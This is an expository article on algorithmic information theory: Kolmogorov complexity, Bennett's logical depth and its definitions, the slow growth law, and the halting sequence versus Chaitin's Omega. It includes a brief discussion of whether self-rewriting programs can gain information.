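# Logical depth and time-bounded complexity: measuring what computation adds

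## What Kolmogorov complexity counts and why it gives computation almost no credit

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object, such as a number, a text or a table, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, and it grew into the field of algorithmic information theory. The measure ignores how long the program runs. In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, illustrated what this leaves out with a table of the Moon's positions for a hundred years. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting conditions used to calculate it, but it saves its owner the work of calculating the positions.

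Several later measures take that work into account. Bennett's logical depth counts computing time. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, computational depth and a 2026 measure called epiplexity count only the bits that matter to someone with limited computing time. All of them bear on the argument that a program cut off from the outside world can hardly improve itself, because computation creates almost no information.

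### Programs and their lengths

Here, a program is a string of 0s and 1s that a computer reads and executes. A universal computer can imitate any other computer when given a description of that computer as part of its input. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory were unlimited. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes one fixed universal computer print x and halt.

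Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, imagines that Alice wants to send Bob the first ten billion decimal digits of pi. At 4 bits a digit, the message takes 40 billion bits. Grouping the digits cannot bring it below about 33 billion, because they show no statistical pattern that a code could exploit. Alice can instead send a formula for pi and the number of digits she wants, which takes very few bits, and let Bob's computer calculate the digits. The formula in Bédard's example is the sum 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), which converges so slowly that each further correct digit takes about ten times as many terms as the one before. To get ten billion digits this way, Bob would have to add up a number of terms that itself has about ten billion digits, and no physical computer could finish. K measures only program length, and this program is short, so the string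 still counts as simple.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. The length of y doesn't count. If x is the table of Moon positions and y contains the equations and starting conditions, K(x|y) is small because the program needs only a routine for solving the equations and a few bits for the dates and the layout. If y has nothing to do with x, K(x|y) is about the same as K(x).

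All these numbers depend somewhat on the choice of computer. A string may have a shorter program in Python than in Lisp. But a programmer can write a Python interpreter in Lisp, and that interpreter followed by any Python program is a Lisp program that prints the same string. The shortest Lisp program for x is therefore longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same reasoning works in reverse. The interpreter may be a million bits long, but its length doesn't depend on x. Results about K usually hold only up to a constant of this kind, written c below, and a claim about K means little when the quantities in it are smaller than c.

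By convention, each program must mark its own end, so that a computer reading two programs in a row can tell where the first one stops.

### Most strings have no short program

For every string x, there is a program that contains x verbatim and prints it, so K(x) never exceeds the length of x by more than a small overhead. Most strings have no program much shorter than this, as counting shows. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1 programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one n-bit string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter. A string is incompressible if it has no program appreciably shorter than itself, and a few thousand coin tosses will almost certainly produce such a string.

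Records of coin tosses therefore have the highest values of K. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, concludes that algorithmic information is best seen as a measure of randomness. A genome or a book contains less algorithmic information than a random string of the same length because its parts have to fit together, and the information it does contain reflects its accidental features rather than its organization. A table of Moon positions has a K not far above that of a long row of zeros, so a high K is not what makes the table valuable.

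No program can compute K for every string. If some program M could, a programmer could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, uses M to find the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Suppose M and the search loop together take 100,000 bits. Writing the number one million into the program takes about 40 more. This program of about 100,040 bits would then print a string that, by assumption, no program of a million bits or fewer can print, so M cannot exist. The same argument rules out a longer M, because the programmer can raise the threshold, and the number of bits needed to write the threshold grows only with its logarithm. This is a rigorous version of Berry's paradox, which arises because the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" itself describes that number in nineteen syllables.

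Chaitin used the same reasoning to show that proof has a limit. For any sound system of axioms, let k be roughly the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems. All but finitely many strings have complexity above k, but no proof from the axioms can show this for any particular string.

We can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate eventually falls to K(x), but K remains uncomputable because we can't tell in general when that has happened. A shorter, slower program may still be running and may yet print x.

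### How much processing can add

Let f be any function that a computer can compute, and let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes it. Then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

To prove this, we build a program for f(x) from a fixed instruction of c bits, followed by the shortest programs for x and f. The instruction is to run the first program, feed its output to the second, and print the result. The combined program has length K(x) + K(f) + c, so the shortest program for f(x) is at most that long.

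Because programs mark their own end, the instruction needs no extra bits to separate the two. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) lists the inequality under the name "information non-increase". The name is a little too strong, because f(x) can be a million bits more complex than x if the program for f contains a table of a million random bits. But those bits came from the programmer, not from running f.

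Suppose that a 2,000-bit program prints a billion decimal digits. The string's complexity is then at most 2,000 bits, though copying out the digits without knowing their source would take about 3.3 billion. If a second program, 500 bits long, scrambles the digits, for instance by squaring the whole billion-digit number and keeping the middle of the result, the new string has a complexity of at most 2,500 bits plus the constant. Repeating the scrambling a billion times adds only the bits needed to specify the number of rounds, because a loop can reuse the same 500 bits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) describes a standard coding in which a number n takes about log n + 2 log log n bits (with logarithms to base 2), or some 40 bits for a billion. After a billion rounds of arithmetic on billion-digit numbers, the complexity is therefore at most roughly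 2,540 bits plus a constant.

The inequality doesn't include running time, so the bound is the same whether the rounds take an afternoon or billions of years. It also doesn't limit how much information a computation can destroy. A trivial program that replaces every digit with a zero destroys nearly all the information in a complex string at once.

### The data processing inequality

Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory contains a similar result, but it starts from probabilities rather than programs. The entropy H(X) of a random quantity X is, to within one bit, the average number of bits that the best code needs to report its outcome. In another of Bédard's examples, eight horses run a race with chances of winning of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. Reporting the winner takes 2 bits on average, because the favourites get short codewords, compared with 3 bits if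 all eight horses were equally likely to win.

The mutual information I(W;X) is the number of bits by which knowledge of X reduces the uncertainty about some source W, again on average. The data processing inequality concerns what happens when someone processes X into Y without going back to the source:

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

For example, W could be a number plate, X a blurred photograph of it, and Y the same photograph after sharpening. The sharpened photograph cannot contain more information about the plate than the blurred one, although a person may find it much easier to read. This is because Y adds nothing about W once X is available, so X and Y together carry exactly I(W;X), which must be at least the I(W;Y) that Y carries alone.

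Shannon's quantities are defined for probability distributions, and Kolmogorov's for individual strings. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that the two can differ greatly. A source that sends only one of two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is an incompressible string as long as an encyclopedia. Kolmogorov thought that the probabilistic definition suited "a stream of congratulatory telegrams", but doubted that anyone could apply it to the information in a novel. If a distribution has a short description, the two measures agree on average, since the expected value of K exceeds the entropy by at most the length of that description plus a constant.

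The two inequalities also differ in whether they allow for randomness. The inequality for K(f(x)) limits the total information in the output and holds only for deterministic processing. A program that can toss a coin can exceed this limit, since a million tosses add about a million bits. Shannon's inequality limits the information that the output carries about something else. Coin tosses add no such information, so the inequality holds for random processing too. Leonid Levin proved a counterpart for individual strings. Deterministic processing of x cannot increase the information that x carries about another string y by more than K(f) plus a constant. Random processing can, but only by luck. As Grünwald and Vitányi present the result, the probability of gaining d bits about y shrinks in proportion to 2^(−d), so a gain of 20 bits is about a million times less likely than no gain.

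### The information ceiling

These results suggest that a program without outside input can gain almost no information, and therefore almost no ability, by rewriting itself.

This claim, the information ceiling, has had defenders for some time. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the complexity of the nth program in a self-rewriting sequence grows no faster than the logarithm of n, and infers that very little knowledge could be gained in practice. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) cites the data processing inequality and Levin's results to argue that language models are not close to self-improvement unless they acquire a way to build symbolic models.

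The first sentence of the claim is close to a theorem if "information" means K. The second also requires that ability cannot grow much while K stays the same, which does not follow from either theory. The table of Moon positions makes this premise look doubtful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to an assumption shared by Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories, that the recipient of the information has unlimited computing power. Such a recipient could work out the whole table from the equations instantly and would not need a printed copy, but astronomers and programs running on real machines have limited computing power.

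Kolmogorov saw this gap from the start. In the closing remarks of his 1965 paper, quoted in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023), he wrote that his definition has an "important deficiency" because it does not account for how hard it is to get from the program to the object. He noted that some objects have very short programs that would take unrealistically long to run. He announced a further study but never published one. It would have had to start from a case like the billion digits above, where a long computation ends with hardly more information than it began with, and explain what the running time added.

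## A million digits of pi: Bennett's logical depth

In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), Bennett proposed measuring what a computation adds by the time it would take to repeat. An object is logically deep if every plausible way of producing it takes a long time; otherwise it is shallow. The main difficulty is defining "plausible" precisely, and Bennett tried three definitions before settling on a fourth.

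### Coin tosses, zeros and pi

This section compares three strings of a million decimal digits: random digits, zeros, and the decimals of pi. A computer can produce the first two quickly, even from a program that is about as short as possible. The random digits have no program much shorter than one that contains all 3.3 million bits verbatim. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that such a program still has to write the string but doesn't have to search for anything. A short, fast loop produces the zeros.

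Every known short program for the first million digits of pi has to calculate them, and needs perhaps a few thousand bits. A program that contains the digits verbatim only has to copy them, but it is 3.3 million bits long. If the digits had come from the copying program, it would be a vast coincidence that its 3.3 million bits agree with pi. In a later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett counts the avoidable bits of a program as ad hoc assumptions. The short program has almost none, so the digits more plausibly came from a calculation, and they are evidence that somebody or something carried it out.

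Logical depth measures the length of an object's computational history, which can be much shorter than its age. The isotopes in an old rock show how long ago it solidified, but Bennett would not call the rock deep if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly. A fossil is deep because it could not plausibly have arisen without a long evolution.

### Three definitions that Bennett rejected

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, reproduce the definitions from the 1988 paper in order. The first takes the depth of a string to be the running time of its shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for a million digits of pi used the slow series from Bédard's example, which no physical computer could finish adding up, while a program only 500 bits longer used a modern method and finished in seconds. Under the first definition, the digits would have an enormous depth only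 because the slow program is 500 bits shorter. On another universal computer, the faster program might be the shorter one and the depth would drop to a few seconds, so this definition depends too heavily on the choice of computer to be a useful measure.

Under the second definition, depth is the least running time among all programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one, where s is the significance level. With s = 1,000, both programs for pi would qualify on either computer, so the depth would be a few seconds on both, give or take the difference in the computers' speeds.

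This solves the stability problem as Bennett saw it, but it doesn't account for how many programs print the string. If coin tosses supply a program's bits, a particular n-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−n). If a string had one slow program of 1,000 bits and 2^50 fast programs of 1,050 bits, each fast program would be 2^50 times less likely than the slow one, but together they would be exactly as likely. A random program that printed this string would have an even chance of being fast. Yet at s = 20 the second definition excludes every fast program and classifies the string as deep. Bennett thought that such "deterministically deep but probabilistically shallow" objects might exist, although nobody had proved it.

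The third definition therefore adds up the probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability that a random program prints x and halts, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. As t grows, P_t(x) rises towards P(x). The depth of x at significance level s is the time t at which the ratio P_t(x)/P(x) reaches 2^(−s). In the example, the ratio reaches one half as soon as the 2^50 fast programs have finished, so the string is shallow.

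This version works like a statistical test. If a string is deeper than t at s = 20, fewer than one in a million of the random computations that print it finish within t steps. The hypothesis that the string arose within t steps is then less likely than 20 tails in a row from a fair coin.

### The definition he adopted

Bennett's final definition turns on whether the program itself can be shortened. A program p is a string of bits, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity K(p) of its own. Writing |p| for its length, the depth of x at significance level s is

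D_s(x) = the least running time of any program p that prints x and has |p| − K(p) < s.

A program counts if fewer than s of its bits are avoidable. The program that contains a million digits of pi verbatim fails this test unless s is in the millions, because a few thousand bits are enough to calculate the digits and rebuild the program around them. A typical program in the group of 2^50 fast programs passes. Almost none of its 1,050 bits are avoidable, because it determines x, which accounts for 1,000 bits, and picking it out from the others in the group takes 50 more. The string therefore again counts as shallow.

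The third and fourth definitions are nearly equivalent. Bennett showed that converting between them leaves the time unchanged and shifts s by at most about log s bits. He preferred the fourth because it seemed to give a stronger form of the slow growth law, his theorem that a fast process has only a small probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one.

Later authors have mostly gone back to the second definition. Antunes, Souto and Teixeira, in *Robustness of Logical Depth*, describe it as the most commonly used in the literature, and *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) prefers it as "more intuitive". Sunehag's 2026 framework also builds on it. This simpler version compares the length of p with K(x), whereas Bennett compares it with K(p). Because p determines x, K(p) cannot be smaller than K(x) by more than a constant. Any program that passes the simpler test therefore also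 passes Bennett's, after a constant adjustment to s. A program can pass Bennett's test and fail the simpler one, as the 2^50 fast programs do, so Bennett's depth can be lower than the simpler one but not appreciably higher.

### Reading depth off a list of programs

Take a string of a million bits with K = 1,000, and suppose that only three of its programs matter.

| Program | Length in bits | Bits above the shortest | Running time in steps |
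|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1,000 | 0 | 10^12 |
| Slightly longer | 1,050 | 50 | 10^9 |
| "Print" | 1,000,020 | 999,020 | 10^6 |

In the simpler version, programs can be up to 1,020 bits long when s = 20. Only the shortest program qualifies, and the depth is 10^12 steps, or about 17 minutes on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. At s = 100 the limit is 1,100 bits, the second program also qualifies, and the depth falls to 10^9 steps, or one second. At s = 1,000,000 the limit is 1,001,000 bits, the print program qualifies too, and the depth falls to 10^6 steps, or a thousandth of a second.

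The depth therefore drops at s = 50 and again at s = 999,020, and the range of s over which it keeps each value shows how strong the evidence for that value is. Anyone who thinks the string took fewer than 10^9 steps to make has to accept a program 999,020 bits longer than the shortest one. The evidence for 10^12 steps is weaker but still good, since coin tosses would produce the second program only about once for every 10^15 times they produced the first. That evidence would disappear if there were 2^50 programs like the second one. Bennett's version would then give a depth of 10^9 steps already at s = 20, while the simpler version would still give 10^12.

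Computational depth uses the same tradeoff between program length and running time, but it fixes a time limit and counts the extra bits a program needs to meet it.

### Why pi is only moderately deep

The slow series does not affect the depth of pi if a program of nearly the same length uses a faster method. Plus' *Celebrating new pi record* describes the Chudnovsky algorithm, which sums a series that converges much faster, as the most efficient method known. Its running time for n digits grows in proportion to n(log n)^3, according to The Aperiodical. For a million digits, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its cube about 8,000, so, constant factors aside, calculating the digits takes some 8,000 times as many steps as copying them.

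That ratio grows slowly. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports a calculation of 314 trillion digits that took nearly 110 days on a single server, an average of about 33 million digits a second. Even for that many digits, the cube of the logarithm is only about 110,000. The digits of pi are deeper than random digits, but their depth grows only a little faster than their number.

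These figures are upper limits, because a faster short program may exist that nobody has found. To rule that out, a mathematician would have to show that every program of about that length is slow. Bennett therefore says only that the second million digits of pi may be deep.

### A string built to be deep

Mathematicians can construct provably deep strings with a diagonal argument, which builds an object that differs from everything on a given list, in this case the outputs of all short, fast programs. To produce a string of N bits, they define a procedure that runs every program shorter than N/2 bits for 2^N steps, records what each has printed, and then prints the first N-bit string, in alphabetical order, that isn't among the results. Such a string must exist because there are fewer than 2^(N/2) such programs and 2^N strings.

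Let N be 10,000, and suppose the recipe takes 2,000 bits to write down. The string it prints has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 2,000 bits. By construction, no program shorter than 5,000 bits prints it within 2^10,000 steps. In the simpler version, its depth is therefore more than 2^10,000 steps at every significance level below 3,000. Following the recipe means running up to 2^5,000 programs for 2^10,000 steps each, for a total of up to 2^15,000 steps, a number with about 4,500 digits.

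Bennett's own construction takes more computation, because it has to satisfy the definition based on probability. It simulates all computations of fewer than 2^N steps and prints the first N-bit string whose total probability of being produced by them is below 2^(−N/2). This string is 2^N deep at a significance level of about N/2 − log N − c, where c is the length of the recipe apart from N. A computation of 2^N steps can read a program of up to 2^N bits, and there are about 2^(2^N) such programs, so the memory required grows exponentially with N and the time doubly exponentially, which Bennett calls "utterly nonphysical".

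No one knows how much depth a machine with realistic memory can generate. A machine with N bits of memory has 2^N possible states, so it can run for at most 2^N steps before it halts or starts to repeat itself. Whether it can use that time to produce something whose depth is also exponential in N depends on the P versus PSPACE problem. If P equals PSPACE, then some fast algorithm can reach any result that a machine can reach with a modest amount of memory, however long the machine takes. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* lists this among the remaining weaknesses of depth, since no system has been proved to generate more depth than a polynomial in the memory it uses.

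### Depth relative to another object

A string y is deep relative to x if all near-shortest programs that compute y from x are slow. Sunehag's example of a deep object with a short description is a chess endgame table, which lists whether each position with a few pieces left is won, drawn or lost. The rules of chess determine every entry, but filling in the table takes extensive computation. The table is therefore deep relative to the rules, but not relative to a stored copy of itself. Sunehag builds on this to define depth more broadly as the work a particular system still has to do, given what it has already stored.

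Two shallow strings can be deep relative to each other. Let x be a deep string and r a record of coin tosses of the same length. Let y be the string with a 0 wherever x and r agree and a 1 wherever they differ. Then y is as random as r, because the coin tosses decided whether each bit of x was flipped. Both r and y are thus almost certainly incompressible and shallow. But comparing them in the same way quickly recovers x, so the pair is deep. A short program given only r cannot compute y quickly, because it could then compute x quickly too.

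### How far depth can be trusted

No program can compute depth for every string, but proving that a string is shallow is generally harder than proving that it is deep. To prove that a string is deep, one needs a short program for it, however slow, and a check that no program up to s bits longer prints it within the given time. The check takes exponential time, but it always finishes. To prove that a string is shallow, one generally has to show that a fast program for it is close to the shortest, which requires a lower bound on K. Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of such bounds for all but the simplest strings.

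Depth also depends more on the choice of computer than K does. Changing the computer changes K by at most a constant, but in Bennett's example, a task that takes t steps on one machine may take t² + 4t + 23 on another. Differences in depth mean little unless they are larger than this kind of slowdown, and the strings should be longer than a few thousand bits.

A more surprising weakness is that depth can change sharply with s, which Bennett introduced to make the measure stable. Antunes and colleagues proved that increasing s by a constant can reduce the depth of an n-bit string from at least 2^n steps to about n log n. This happens with strings that are nearly incompressible. For example, the shortest program for such a string might be 30 bits shorter than the print program, while every program up to 20 bits longer than the shortest is extremely slow. The string is then very deep at s =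 20 but shallow at s = 30, where the print program is short enough to count.

*On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2017) showed that raising s by a single bit can have an even larger effect. The largest resulting drop in depth, taken over all n-bit strings, grows faster than any computable function of n. For the simpler version of depth, the proof is an averaging argument. Let φ(n) be the greatest depth of any n-bit string at s = 0. If a computable function bounded φ(n), we could compute K(x) by running every program not much longer than x for that many steps and taking the length of the shortest one that printed x. K is uncomputable, so no such bound exists. Once s reaches about n, the print program is short enough to count, and the depth is small. The deepest string therefore loses nearly all its depth in roughly n one-bit steps, so at least one step must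 lower it by about φ(n)/n or more, which still outgrows every computable function.

The 2017 paper's proof of the result for Bennett's final version wrongly assumed that a string's shortest program is its only incompressible program. A longer program may also be incompressible and run faster. In *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines* (2019), Vitányi acknowledged the mistake and published a repair based on computers whose every step can be undone. The diagonal construction also leads to the same result. If we replace its limit of 2^N steps with any other computable limit, the resulting string is deeper than that limit when s is a little under N/2, but its depth is at most the print program's running time when s is about N. Depth must therefore drop enormously at one of the roughly N/2 increases in s between those values.

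The depth of an n-bit string has an upper limit, but the limit is of little practical help because it grows faster than any computable function. It comes from the busy beaver function BB(n), which is the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits. The shortest program for an n-bit string is at most n + O(log n) bits long, so the string's depth cannot exceed BB(n + O(log n)).

These jumps are a serious problem if depth must be a single number. They matter less if depth is a curve with one value for each s, as Vereshchagin and Shen treat it. They measure time on the busy beaver scale and show that several independently motivated definitions give the same curve, up to logarithmic errors. The claim that a string is deep is then stronger the larger s can be before the claim fails. The string built by the diagonal recipe remains deep up to an s of about 3,000 bits, and changing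 s from 20 to 30 does not change its depth.

Even a reliable value for an object's depth does not show whether the object is useful. Bennett's 1988 paper equates the value of a message with the work its receiver would otherwise have to do to reproduce it. Bennett grants that this differs from usefulness. He wanted a property of an object's structure rather than its function, so that a dead body or a fossil could count as complex. His example of a deep object is a beer-can pull-tab lying on the ground. He calls it a worthless by-product of evolution, but no one could explain its origin without assuming a civilization that makes beer cans.

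Logical depth doesn't measure usefulness. The string from the diagonal recipe would take at least 2^10,000 steps to recompute but has no practical use, while a secret key made from coin tosses is shallow and can protect a bank account. Long computation can make the contents of a self-rewriting program much deeper while hardly changing their Kolmogorov complexity, but the added depth doesn't by itself make the program better at anything.

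## Two records of the halting problem: the slow growth law

The halting problem asks whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. The answers still exist, and the halting sequence lists them with one bit for each program. Omega, a number Chaitin introduced in the 1970s, encodes the same answers in exponentially fewer bits, but recovering them takes longer than any computable time limit.

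The two records have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program, given enough time, can turn either into the other. But the halting sequence is extremely deep and Omega is shallow, so by Bennett's slow growth law no quick method can turn Omega into the halting sequence.

### The halting sequence

The halting sequence has one bit for each program, with shorter programs first. The bit is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who had the sequence could settle many mathematical questions by looking up one bit. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and halt only if it finds one. Its bit is 0 if the hypothesis is true and 1 if it is false.

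Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz (1994), in *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, point out that the first n bits of the sequence contain only about log n bits of information. To reconstruct the entries for the first million programs, we only need to know how many of them halt, which takes at most 20 bits. We run them all in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest must run forever. This method needs only a short program, but the last of the halting programs may take an extremely long time to finish.

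### Omega

Omega is the probability that a universal computer halts when coin tosses supply the bits of its program. A particular program p comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt.

The exact value depends on the computer, but it always lies between 0 and 1, and we can write it in binary.

Suppose Omega's first four binary digits are 1011. Omega is then more than 11/16 and less than 12/16. We run all programs in parallel and keep a running total, adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p halts. Say that three programs have halted so far, with lengths of 1, 3 and 4 bits. The total is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16. If any other program of up to 4 bits halted later, it would add at least 1/16 and bring the total to 12/16 or more, which is above Omega. So no other program of up to 4 bits will ever halt.

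The same reasoning works for any n. Once the running total reaches the number given by the first n bits of Omega, no program of up to n bits that is still running will ever halt. There are about 2^n programs of up to n bits, within a factor of two, so n bits of Omega settle about 2^n cases of the halting problem.

Barmpalias (2017) reports in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* that this rate is the best possible, up to a constant factor. The opposite direction requires more bits. Calculating the first n bits of Omega takes about n² × 2^n bits of the halting sequence, because many longer programs may also halt, and their small contributions can add up and change earlier digits. For one simple machine, the calculation in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* covered all halting programs of up to 84 bits and established the first 64 bits of Omega exactly.

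Omega is also incompressible. *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems* (Tadaki, 2009) recounts how Chaitin proved this from Omega's power to settle halting questions. Suppose a program of n − d bits could print the first n bits of Omega. A program longer by a constant c bits could then use those bits to find every halting program of up to n bits, collect their outputs, and print the first string that isn't among them. No program of n bits or fewer prints this string, so the new program, which has n − d + c bits, must be longer than n bits. This means d is smaller than c. A program that prints the first n bits of Omega can therefore be shorter than n bits by at most a constant, which makes Omega as shallow as a record of coin tosses.

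### Why nobody can use Omega

Bennett wrote that Omega "embodies an enormous amount of wisdom in a very small space". Barmpalias reports that Calude and colleagues worked out that, for a machine of their own design, the first 7,780 bits of Omega contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis. Those bits fit in less than a kilobyte. A halting sequence covering all programs of the same length would need more than 2^7,780 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

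To extract the answer, however, we would have to wait until the running total matched all 7,780 bits. Every halting program of up to 7,780 bits would have finished by then, so the wait is at least as long as the slowest of them takes. No computable function f(n) can bound the wait for n bits at every n. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running each n-bit program for f(n) steps and concluding that any program still running would never halt. The wait in fact grows faster than any computable function of n, according to Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*.

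This argument only shows that one way of using Omega is slow. To rule out faster ways, we need the slow growth law.

### What the slow growth law says

Take any string x, and let coin tosses supply a program q that reads x and prints a string y. For any two significance levels s1 < s2, Bennett proved that

the probability that D_s2(y) > D_s1(x) + (running time of q) + c is less than about 2^(−(s2 − s1)).

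The output is unlikely to be deeper than the input by more than the processing time. The constant c covers the time needed to join two programs, and "about" allows for a constant factor. The significance level has to rise between input and output because, if s1 and s2 were equal, the bound on the probability would be about 1 and therefore uninformative.

Let s1 = 20 and s2 = 70, and suppose x has a depth of a million steps at level 20. By the definition of depth, some program p with fewer than 20 avoidable bits prints x in a million steps. If q also runs for a million steps, then p followed by q prints y in two million steps, plus the small overhead. Suppose y's depth at level 70 is greater than this running time. Then no program with fewer than 70 avoidable bits prints y that quickly, so the joined program must have at least 70. We call any q for which this happens lucky.

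The rest of the proof shows that lucky programs are rare, because otherwise p would have too many avoidable bits. Coin tosses produce a given joined program directly with probability 2^(−|p|−|q|). If it also has a description at least 70 bits shorter, a computer fed with coin tosses prints it with a probability at least 2^70 times as high. Now suppose that q is lucky with probability 2^(−40). Taken together, the joined programs with a lucky q would come up with probability at least

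2^(−|p|) × 2^(−40) × 2^70 = 2^(−(|p| − 30)).

All of them begin with p. Since programs mark their own end, a short routine can extract p from the front, so the process would produce p with about this probability. By a theorem of Levin's, an object produced with probability 2^(−k) has a program of about k bits. That would make p about 30 bits longer than necessary, but we chose p to be fewer than 20 bits longer than necessary. To avoid this contradiction, the probability of a lucky q must be about 2^(−50) or lower, which is less than one in 10^15.

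A similar argument applies when somebody chooses q deliberately. If p is less than 20 bits too long, the joined program can be at least 70 bits too long only if q is at least about 50 bits long. A fast program can therefore produce a much deeper output, but only if it is long enough to account for the difference.

### A shorter proof for infinite sequences

Bennett calls an infinite sequence strongly deep if, for every computable time limit and every fixed significance level, all sufficiently long initial segments have depth greater than the limit. The slow growth law is simpler for infinite sequences. If a program can compute a strongly deep sequence from another sequence within a computable time limit, the other sequence must be strongly deep too.

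*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) gives a proof of a few lines that uses probabilities instead of program lengths. Let m(x) be the probability that a random program prints x, with no limit on its running time. Let p be any computable function that assigns probabilities to strings, with a total of at most 1. The ratio m(x)/p(x) shows how much more likely x becomes when time is unlimited. A sequence is strongly deep exactly when, for every p, this ratio grows without bound as x runs through the sequence's initial segments.

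Now let F be a computable function that turns each input string into an output string, and suppose that we can also list all the inputs that lead to any given output. Bienvenu and Porter define the probability q of an output as the sum of the probabilities p of all inputs that lead to it. They then take the probability m of each output and divide it among those inputs in proportion to p. An input x receives

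m(F(x)) × p(x)/q(F(x)).

These shares add up to at most 1, and a program can approximate them from below. The function m is the largest of its kind up to a constant factor, so each share is at most a constant times m(x). Dividing by p(x) gives

m(F(x))/q(F(x)) ≤ constant × m(x)/p(x).

If the ratio on the left grows without bound, the ratio on the right must too, so a deep output requires a deep input.

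Bennett's definition of depth uses uncomputable quantities, but the slow growth law doesn't depend on them. *Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) proves slow growth laws for versions of depth based on machines with a fixed amount of memory and on polynomial-time algorithms.

### Applying the law to the two records

The idea of joining programs also shows why the halting sequence is deep. The diagonal construction gave us a 10,000-bit string that a 2,000-bit recipe prints, but that no program shorter than 5,000 bits prints within 2^10,000 steps. For each bit of the string, we can write a program that follows the recipe and halts only if that bit is a 1. Each program is perhaps 2,050 bits long, so a table of the halting sequence for all programs of up to 2,100 bits lets us recover the whole string in 10,000 lookups.

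The lookup program has to contain the recipe, so assume it has about 2,100 bits. The table has about 2^2,101 entries, and reading all of it for every lookup would take a negligible number of steps compared with 2^10,000. Suppose a program shorter than about 2,900 bits could print the table within 2^9,999 steps. Followed by the lookup program, it would make a program shorter than 5,000 bits that prints the diagonal string within 2^10,000 steps, which is impossible. But the table has a program of only about 2,150 bits, because the number of programs that halt is enough to compute it. In the simpler version of depth, the table is therefore at least 2^9,999 steps deep at every significance level up to about 700.

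The same argument works if we replace the limit of 2^10,000 steps in the recipe with any other computable limit and use long enough strings. The halting sequence is therefore deeper than any computable limit, which makes it strongly deep.

Omega is not strongly deep, because no incompressible sequence is. The slow growth law therefore implies that no method with a computable time limit can turn Omega into the halting sequence. *Chaitin Ω Numbers and Strong Reducibilities* (Calude and Nies, 1997) proves this directly for every incompressible sequence. It also shows that one can compute in advance how many bits of Omega a program needs to produce the halting sequence, though not how long the calculation will take.

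The difference is just as large for problems that ordinary programs can solve. A program that can consult the halting sequence can solve any of these problems in polynomial time. Juedes and colleagues note that an incompressible sequence like Omega helps a polynomial-time program no more than coin tosses do.

### How fast depth can grow

Under the slow growth law, a computation adds at most about one step of depth for every step it runs, and often far less. A program that counts to a trillion and then prints a single zero adds no depth, because a much faster program prints the same zero. A long computation produces a deep result only if no short program can produce it much faster.

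The diagonal recipe reaches such a result, but it may take 2^15,000 steps to produce a string for which the proof guarantees only 2^10,000 steps of depth. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett argues that much faster methods exist if there are strong enough pseudorandom functions. A short key determines such a function, but no fast test can tell it from a random one. With these functions, a process can produce an object of depth d in a time polynomial in d, such as d² or d³ steps, while using far less memory than d. Bennett thinks some physical processes do this. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

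He illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the solution to turn into a culture of bacteria by itself. The slow growth law rules this out, except with a tiny probability, because bacteria are the product of a long evolution. Adding one bacterium to the flask hardly changes the available energy but greatly increases the depth of the contents. As the bacterium multiplies, it uses up much of that energy, but the depth changes little because a quick process can copy something that is already there.

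Depth can also disappear. Bennett describes a row of cells that repeatedly change colour under a fixed, reversible rule. If the row starts in a simple pattern, its depth at first grows with the length of its history. After an extremely long time, comparable to how long the row takes to return to its starting pattern, the traces of that history are too weak to count as evidence. A nearly incompressible program can then print the pattern directly, and the row is shallow again.

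### Two quick steps that do not make one

Relative shallowness is not transitive. In Bennett's exclusive-or example, b is shallow relative to a and c is shallow relative to b, but c is not shallow relative to a.

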